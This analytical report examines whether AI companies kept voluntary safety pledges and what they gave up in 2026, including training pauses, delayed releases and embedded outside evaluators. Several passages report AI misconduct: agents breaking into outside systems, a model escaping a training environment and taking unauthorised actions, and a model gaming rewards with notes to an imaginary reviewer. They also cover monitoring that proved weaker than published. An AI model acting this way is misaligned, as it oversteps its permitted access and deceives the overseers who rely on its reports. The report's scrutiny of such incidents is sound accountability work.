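Although the promise included a number, outsiders could not check it, because only OpenAI knew how much computing power it had and how much each team used. The public learned of the shortfall from people inside the company. An auditor with access to the logs could have determined in 2023 whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, if OpenAI had first defined what counted as alignment research.

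### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with the British and South Korean governments. Four more joined later. The central promise was that each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do when a model reached them. Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the thresholds, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

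Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reports that ten of the original 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise by the deadline. The Midas Project gave six companies an F and none a grade above B-. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) divides the ten into four that had partly complied and six that had fallen short.

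Around March 2025, xAI had published only a draft and Nvidia had published nothing, according to an early version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By the end of the year both had published finished frameworks, bringing the total to 12 of the 20 signatories. Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and IBM a summary of its existing practices, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks. The other six had published nothing of the kind. Three of them were the Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI), according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

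Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, so the pledge did not cause those. But Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, and xAI released its draft at the same time. The deadline is probably why six companies in three countries finished the same kind of document within days of each other. Anyone can read the documents, so for these companies the promise to publish meets all four conditions.

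The promise to stop fares much worse, because each company sets and applies its own thresholds. Under the Seoul text, companies' approaches also "may evolve" with the science, as long as they explain the changes publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause and published its reasons. It could therefore argue that it followed the Seoul procedure, even though its new policy lets it continue in some situations where the Seoul text calls for it to stop.

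No company is known to have abandoned a frontier model because of the Seoul promise. That could mean no model was dangerous enough to require it, or that no company was willing to keep the promise.

### Late and missing safety reports

Companies have also promised to publish safety information about individual models, which outsiders can check by comparing release and publication dates. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, while calling it the company's most capable model yet. Fortune (2025) considered this a breach of the 2023 commitments, under which Google had agreed to report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art.

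Google published a short report with a brief section on safety 22 days after the release, and the detailed results on 28 April, 34 days after the release. The detailed results showed significant progress in hacking and other risky areas, though not yet to a dangerous level. Google said in its defence that it had labelled the March version experimental and planned to publish a report once the model became generally available. The 2023 text also sets no date for a report. But the public could already use the model, and for the first month people had to decide whether to trust it without the detailed results.

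That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). PauseAI, an activist group that wants to halt frontier development, published the letter. The lawmakers also complained that Google had not said whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google later told Time that the institute had received the model only after its public release. The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before they deploy a model, but only asks them to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so Google may have kept to the wording on outside testing. A late report also does not prove that Google tested late, but without an earlier one, outsiders could not tell.

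Other companies have similar records. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the next month. It also missed its own May 2025 deadline for finalizing its draft framework by about three months. At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK institute pre-release access.

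In most of these cases the company eventually did what it had promised. A delay still matters when the promise is about safety before release, because the company benefits from launching early while users and officials bear the risk.

### What the AI Safety Index adds

Studies of compliance only measure whether a company did what it said, so a company can do well by promising little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) instead grades nine companies against standards that its reviewers consider necessary. Seven experts assessed 37 indicators for the July edition. The scores use the American grade scale, where an A is 4 points and a C is 2. The table's last column compares the grades with the promise made in Seoul.

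| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety | Seoul framework by February 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes, though the Midas Project found it incomplete |
| Z.AI | 0.88 | D- | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | Did not sign |
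| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | Draft only |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The four companies that published a framework on time are also the top four in the index. This is partly because safety frameworks are one of the six areas the reviewers grade. Signing alone seems to mean little, since Alibaba never signed but scored higher than xAI and Mistral, which did.

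The industry was weakest on existential safety, which covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. The reviewers acknowledged some attempts but called them "entirely inadequate". None of the promises in this section requires a working plan for controlling superintelligence, so a company could keep them all and still fail in this area.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face incident or anything the companies did in response.

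Companies that disclose little get lower grades, because the institute relies on public documents and a survey. Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral objected that the index does not suit a company that publishes its weights, which is a fair objection for some safeguards, such as monitoring users. But Meta had published the weights of several models and scored four times as high, and a company that publishes its weights can still write the framework it promised in Seoul.

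### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia, and chief executive Sundar Pichai for Google. According to Hindustan Times, those who attended without signing included Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Amazon and Microsoft had signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges.

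The accord asks each company for four layers of control but sets no dates. Officials announced some dates when they met the six companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them.

| Layer | What the company should do | Date announced on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
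| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the team and the auditor | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

A company that misses these dates faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

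By early December none of the accord's deadlines had passed, so it was too soon to say whether the companies had kept it. The accord does name actions that can be checked, such as having an outside auditor by 31 December. But Business Standard notes that it establishes no common auditor and no single method of testing, so a company could meet the deadline either by hiring a demanding evaluator with wide access or by paying for a brief review of its paperwork.

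The accord is probably not why Anthropic admitted outside evaluators. Before the accord existed, Amodei had committed on 12 September to admitting them, and OpenAI had soon announced the same. A new auditor at Meta, SpaceX, Google or Nvidia would be better evidence that the accord had an effect.

Even the new board committees may be weak. A committee is useful only if it can overrule the chief executive, and Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors on its committee.

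It is also unclear who would check compliance. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, nothing released at first gave it a role in enforcing the accord. A week later its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done the work. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported that he was considering having auditors report to company boards and letting officials verify the results. If the task force gained access to the audits, the accord would be much easier to verify than the 2023 commitments were. The public would still depend on officials to reveal what they found, and the administration presents the accord as one of its achievements.

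### Whether pledges became law

Supporters of voluntary pledges can reply that compliance in the first year or two is the wrong measure. A pledge gets companies to agree on what responsible behaviour looks like, and legislators can then require it. Something like this happened with safety frameworks. Only a few companies had them in 2023, many more promised to write them in 2024, and in 2025 California's SB 53 made them compulsory for large frontier developers. The law also requires a company to follow its own framework and to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Releasing a model today the way Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably break the law.

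How much credit the pledges deserve is less certain. In February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, California legislators introduced SB 1047, which would have required safety plans. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own policies by then, which legislators could have copied without any promise to a government. The Seoul pledges probably spread the practice to companies that would not have adopted it so soon. Once Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had all written frameworks, the industry could hardly argue that writing one was impractical.

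A law built on a pledge also has the pledge's faults. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found many of the companies' commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether they had been kept. Making a vague framework legally binding does not make it clearer, and a company can usually rewrite the framework if it becomes inconvenient. The law does let a regulator demand an explanation, and it adds a fine for a company that publishes no framework.

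Pledges can also take the place of law. In 2025 OpenAI asked for relief from state rules and offered voluntary cooperation in exchange, and Trump has praised the industry's "self-policing" while rejecting federal regulation. But the accord itself says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws. Even government action that builds on a pledge may not last. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report safety test results. Trump revoked it in January 2025, while the voluntary commitments of 2023 stayed in place.

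Approaching legal deadlines seem to influence companies at least as much as promises do. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the deadlines for complying with American and European law approached. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

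Companies nevertheless keep signing new pledges. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten for responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes their aim as a "human-centred approach", which almost any company could claim to take.

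Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after signing a pledge, each company publish what it has done about every promise and whether it acted differently because of the pledge. For the White House accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027. It could name the auditor, describe what the auditor had access to, and list the problems found and fixed. A company would lose little by publishing most of this, and comparing its report with its competitors' would make any omission easy to spot.

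## What developers gave up in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, postponed a new model and held others back from the public, and both say they lost part of their lead as a result. A sacrifice is better evidence of a company's intentions than a promise, as long as the sacrifice was real and the company had no other reason to make it. The companies hold most of the evidence on both points.

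| Act | Date | Length | Scope | Claimed cost | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos | February to June | About four months | Release to the public | A large part of a lead of several months | Anyone can see the release date, but only insiders know when the model was ready |
| Anthropic moves product engineers | From April | Until each team met set criteria | About 150 engineers | Most new product features | Anthropic's staff |
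| OpenAI pauses some training | August | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | The latest models it meant to release | Significant costs and delays | OpenAI's staff |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training tasks | After the July incidents | Several weeks | Unreleased models | None stated | Anthropic's staff |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation | September | Not stated | Its most capable models | A "real competitive cost" | OpenAI's staff |
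| OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Not stated | The rollout | None stated | Customers |
| Anthropic postpones its next model | November to January | At least six weeks | Pretraining of one model | A delay that Amodei called "substantial" | METR's team at Anthropic, if it sees the schedule |
| Anthropic tries a waiting period | Announced 30 November | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier | Research on making later models more capable | None stated | METR's team, if it sees records of use |

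### The pauses after the July break-ins

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early signs emerged that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while OpenAI looked for evidence of good behaviour in smaller runs. OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from running code in its research clusters and assessed each job before letting it resume.

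Part of what developers gave up was computing power. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is only part of what OpenAI runs. The company would not say when the training slowdown had started or when it would end, according to a Guardian report relayed by The Insider, a Russian news site.

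On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into real computer systems in three cases during cybersecurity tests. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described the response as a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower response, in which the company suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and took the riskier practice tasks out of reinforcement learning. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August.

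Anthropic had made larger changes before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game its rewards. For example, the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" and piling up caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April the company stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10 percent of the tasks. Around the same time, it moved the 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

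Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI's next pause was just as ad hoc. On 20 September a research model escaped a restricted training environment, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI linked the new pause to the escape.

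In its 30 November statement, OpenAI cited the cost of the September pause as an example of why every laboratory should follow the same standards. It therefore had a reason to stress the cost, and it gave no figure.

### Anthropic's next model

Amodei announced the six-week delay on 30 November. He said that no security incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Business Today reported in *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* that smaller research projects continue during the delay.

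Anthropic is using the time mainly for security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

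Anthropic had disclosed the delay before 30 November. Tech Trenches found it among the investor risks in the share prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October. The company wrote that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so this is good evidence that Anthropic changed its schedule. It does not confirm the original date, which outsiders never saw.

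The 14-day wait is harder to check because Anthropic decides what counts as exempt safety research. An engineer who uses a new model to find flaws in a training method might make the next model both safer and more capable. An evaluator could review such cases, but Anthropic has not promised to publish a record of them.

### Models held back from the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reported that Anthropic limited access to a closed network of partners because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quoted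 him.

This restriction was probably the largest sacrifice of the year, but Tech Trenches also reported that an unauthorised group got access to the model on the day of the announcement. The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June does not count as a sacrifice, because the government ordered it.

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. It said it had to weigh the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Google also restricted the release of its Gemini 4 Argon.

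Anthropic was still holding some models back at the end of November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, though the company had updated Mythos and Fable that month. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one advanced model for more testing and better monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. That delay may be important because a model can speed up AI research only once the company's own researchers are using it.

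### How much progress a delay is worth

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a delay of d days corresponds to 14 × d ÷ 365 points. The last column uses double that rate, because METR found that Anthropic's models had recently improved about twice as fast as before.

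| Delay | Length | Points at 14 a year | Points at 28 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause, or one of Anthropic's waits | 14 days | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic's postponed model | 6 weeks | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Claude Mythos | About 4 months | 4.7 | 9.3 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, raised the record from 169 to 174. On the earlier trend, that gain would have taken about four months, roughly three times as long as the six-week delay.

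The points rest on the assumption that all progress stops during a delay, which never happened. Anthropic continued its smaller projects, and OpenAI's August pause did not cover earlier stages of training. A delay at one company may not lower the record, because a rival can set it instead. Epoch reported on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI, the delay would use up almost half of its lead. If the two companies were level, it could put Anthropic behind. So the delay can be a real concession, as Amodei says, even if a critic is right that it will hardly slow AI.

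### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also given up some privacy. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company computers, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations.

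| Evaluator | What it examines | Length | What it may publish | What the company can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Not stated | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval | Narrow categories of information agreed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions |
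| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Its findings | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in 2027 | Its findings on released models | Results for models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Confidential information |

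Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction by Anthropic was justified, but may not reveal what the company removed. Other evaluators have fewer rights under the three tiers Anthropic plans. Those in the middle tier get less access than METR but can publish without permission. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs approval before it publishes anything.

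OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment but got access to one training run. None of the organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

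Apollo also works under an unusual rule about what employees say. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system failed for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unflattering, but it can remove the evidence behind the finding. Readers would then have to trust Apollo without seeing that evidence.

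Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but these terms fall short of that. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers, so he has a grievance as well as first-hand knowledge. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

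The new terms improve on what OpenAI offered in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the two groups could not independently disclose what it removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

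Both companies still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's evaluators may not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic also keeps METR's embedded team apart from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explained. These rules reduce the conflict of interest, but a company that dislikes a report can still decline to renew the arrangement.

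A developer can also shut out one evaluator while letting in another. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests. A few weeks earlier the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its hacking tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The timing looks bad but does not prove retaliation. Anthropic said it was working to expand access to the model.

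### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low" in July 2026, up from "very low" in its previous report. METR published a review of the new rating on 20 October. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low.

METR agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the public version left out, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

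If the models are safe because their abilities are limited, that protection weakens with every improvement, and a six-week delay is useful only if Anthropic's safeguards are better by the end of it. Moving more than 100 people to work on safeguards is therefore at least as important as the delay.

The review also shows that an evaluator with close ties to Anthropic can criticise the company publicly when criticism is unwelcome. It appeared six days before Anthropic filed its prospectus. According to Infobae, METR had by then been reviewing the company's risk reports for a year. The review is therefore better evidence about that longer relationship than about the embedded team, which Anthropic had announced only five days before the review appeared.

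### What carried on

Developers kept releasing products, so a customer would hardly have noticed a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first call for pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In his Thanksgiving newsletter, Mowshowitz also discussed OpenAI's new Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 and a strong new Gemini model called Neon.

Anthropic also continued to attract investment. Its shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81 billion, and they rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches noted that index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them. The rise therefore suggests only that the delay didn't alarm investors, not that they liked it.

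Progress in pretraining sped up. METR calculated from data OpenAI published in November that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's August pause could not have changed this, because it applied to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Anthropic's delay does affect pretraining, but it came too late to show up in these figures, which cover only OpenAI's models.

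Some employees thought their companies were doing far too little. The Center for AI Safety reported that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's safety culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

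Both men had seen more than outsiders can. But they are two people out of thousands, and their resignations don't show how many of their colleagues were satisfied. They also left before Anthropic announced its October and November measures, so their departures can't be read as a judgment of those measures.

### Why the companies did it

A company may have done each of these things out of concern for safety. It could also have wanted to avoid lawsuits, make its product more reliable, cope with a shortage of computing power, or get good publicity. These motives often lead to the same act, so the useful evidence is anything that only one of them explains.

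A shortage of computing power fits the restriction on Mythos best. A company that cannot serve a large model to everyone might limit it to partners and call that caution. Anthropic has since made computing deals worth $500 billion, so it clearly wanted more capacity. But it described the danger as hacking, and the version it released in June had extra safeguards against hacking, which a shortage would not explain.

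A chip shortage could also explain the six-week delay if new chips were due only in January. Nobody outside the company can rule this out, though the prospectus gave the theft of weights as the reason. The company would also have a commercial reason to protect its weights, since a thief could sell them to a competitor. A chip shortage is a poor explanation for OpenAI's pauses, because a company short of chips would be unlikely to choose monitoring that uses more of them.

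Fear of liability explains OpenAI's two pauses well. Both came after a model had escaped its controls. If OpenAI had carried on as before after the Hugging Face attack and caused a second break-in, it would have had a very weak defence in court. California sued in November anyway, citing 80 incidents and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Liability explains Anthropic's summer pause almost as well, but it explains the November delay less well because no incident came before it.

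OpenAI probably held back GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because of concerns about its reliability. Businesses do not want an agent that does things they have not authorised, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to do so even if the model posed no danger to the public. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to repair its training tasks, because a model that learns to cheat in training may also cheat customers, for instance by reporting that a program works when it doesn't.

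The argument that developers held back for publicity rests mostly on timing. Nolan observed that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more safety-conscious while both prepared to sell shares. The Next Web noted that Anthropic cited safety when it held back its most powerful model, yet brought out a version of that model four days before it filed to sell shares. A company that says its model is too good at hacking to release also advertises how capable the model is.

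Yet Anthropic kept quiet about several of its costlier decisions. It did not describe February's discarded training or April's freeze until 31 August, and it first disclosed the six-week delay in a list of investment risks. A company that invented sacrifices for publicity would have announced them sooner and more prominently. Publicity better explains the 14-day wait, which costs little, is hard to check and came with a call for a law that would make rivals wait 60 to 90 days.

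Concern for safety explains the most facts, including the work Anthropic did before any incident, but OpenAI's record contains less evidence that its motive was safety rather than liability. January will be a good test for Anthropic. If it extends the delay while OpenAI releases a better model, publicity and a temporary chip shortage will both become much weaker explanations. If it starts on time, outsiders will need METR to tell them whether the safeguards were ready or the company had simply waited long enough.
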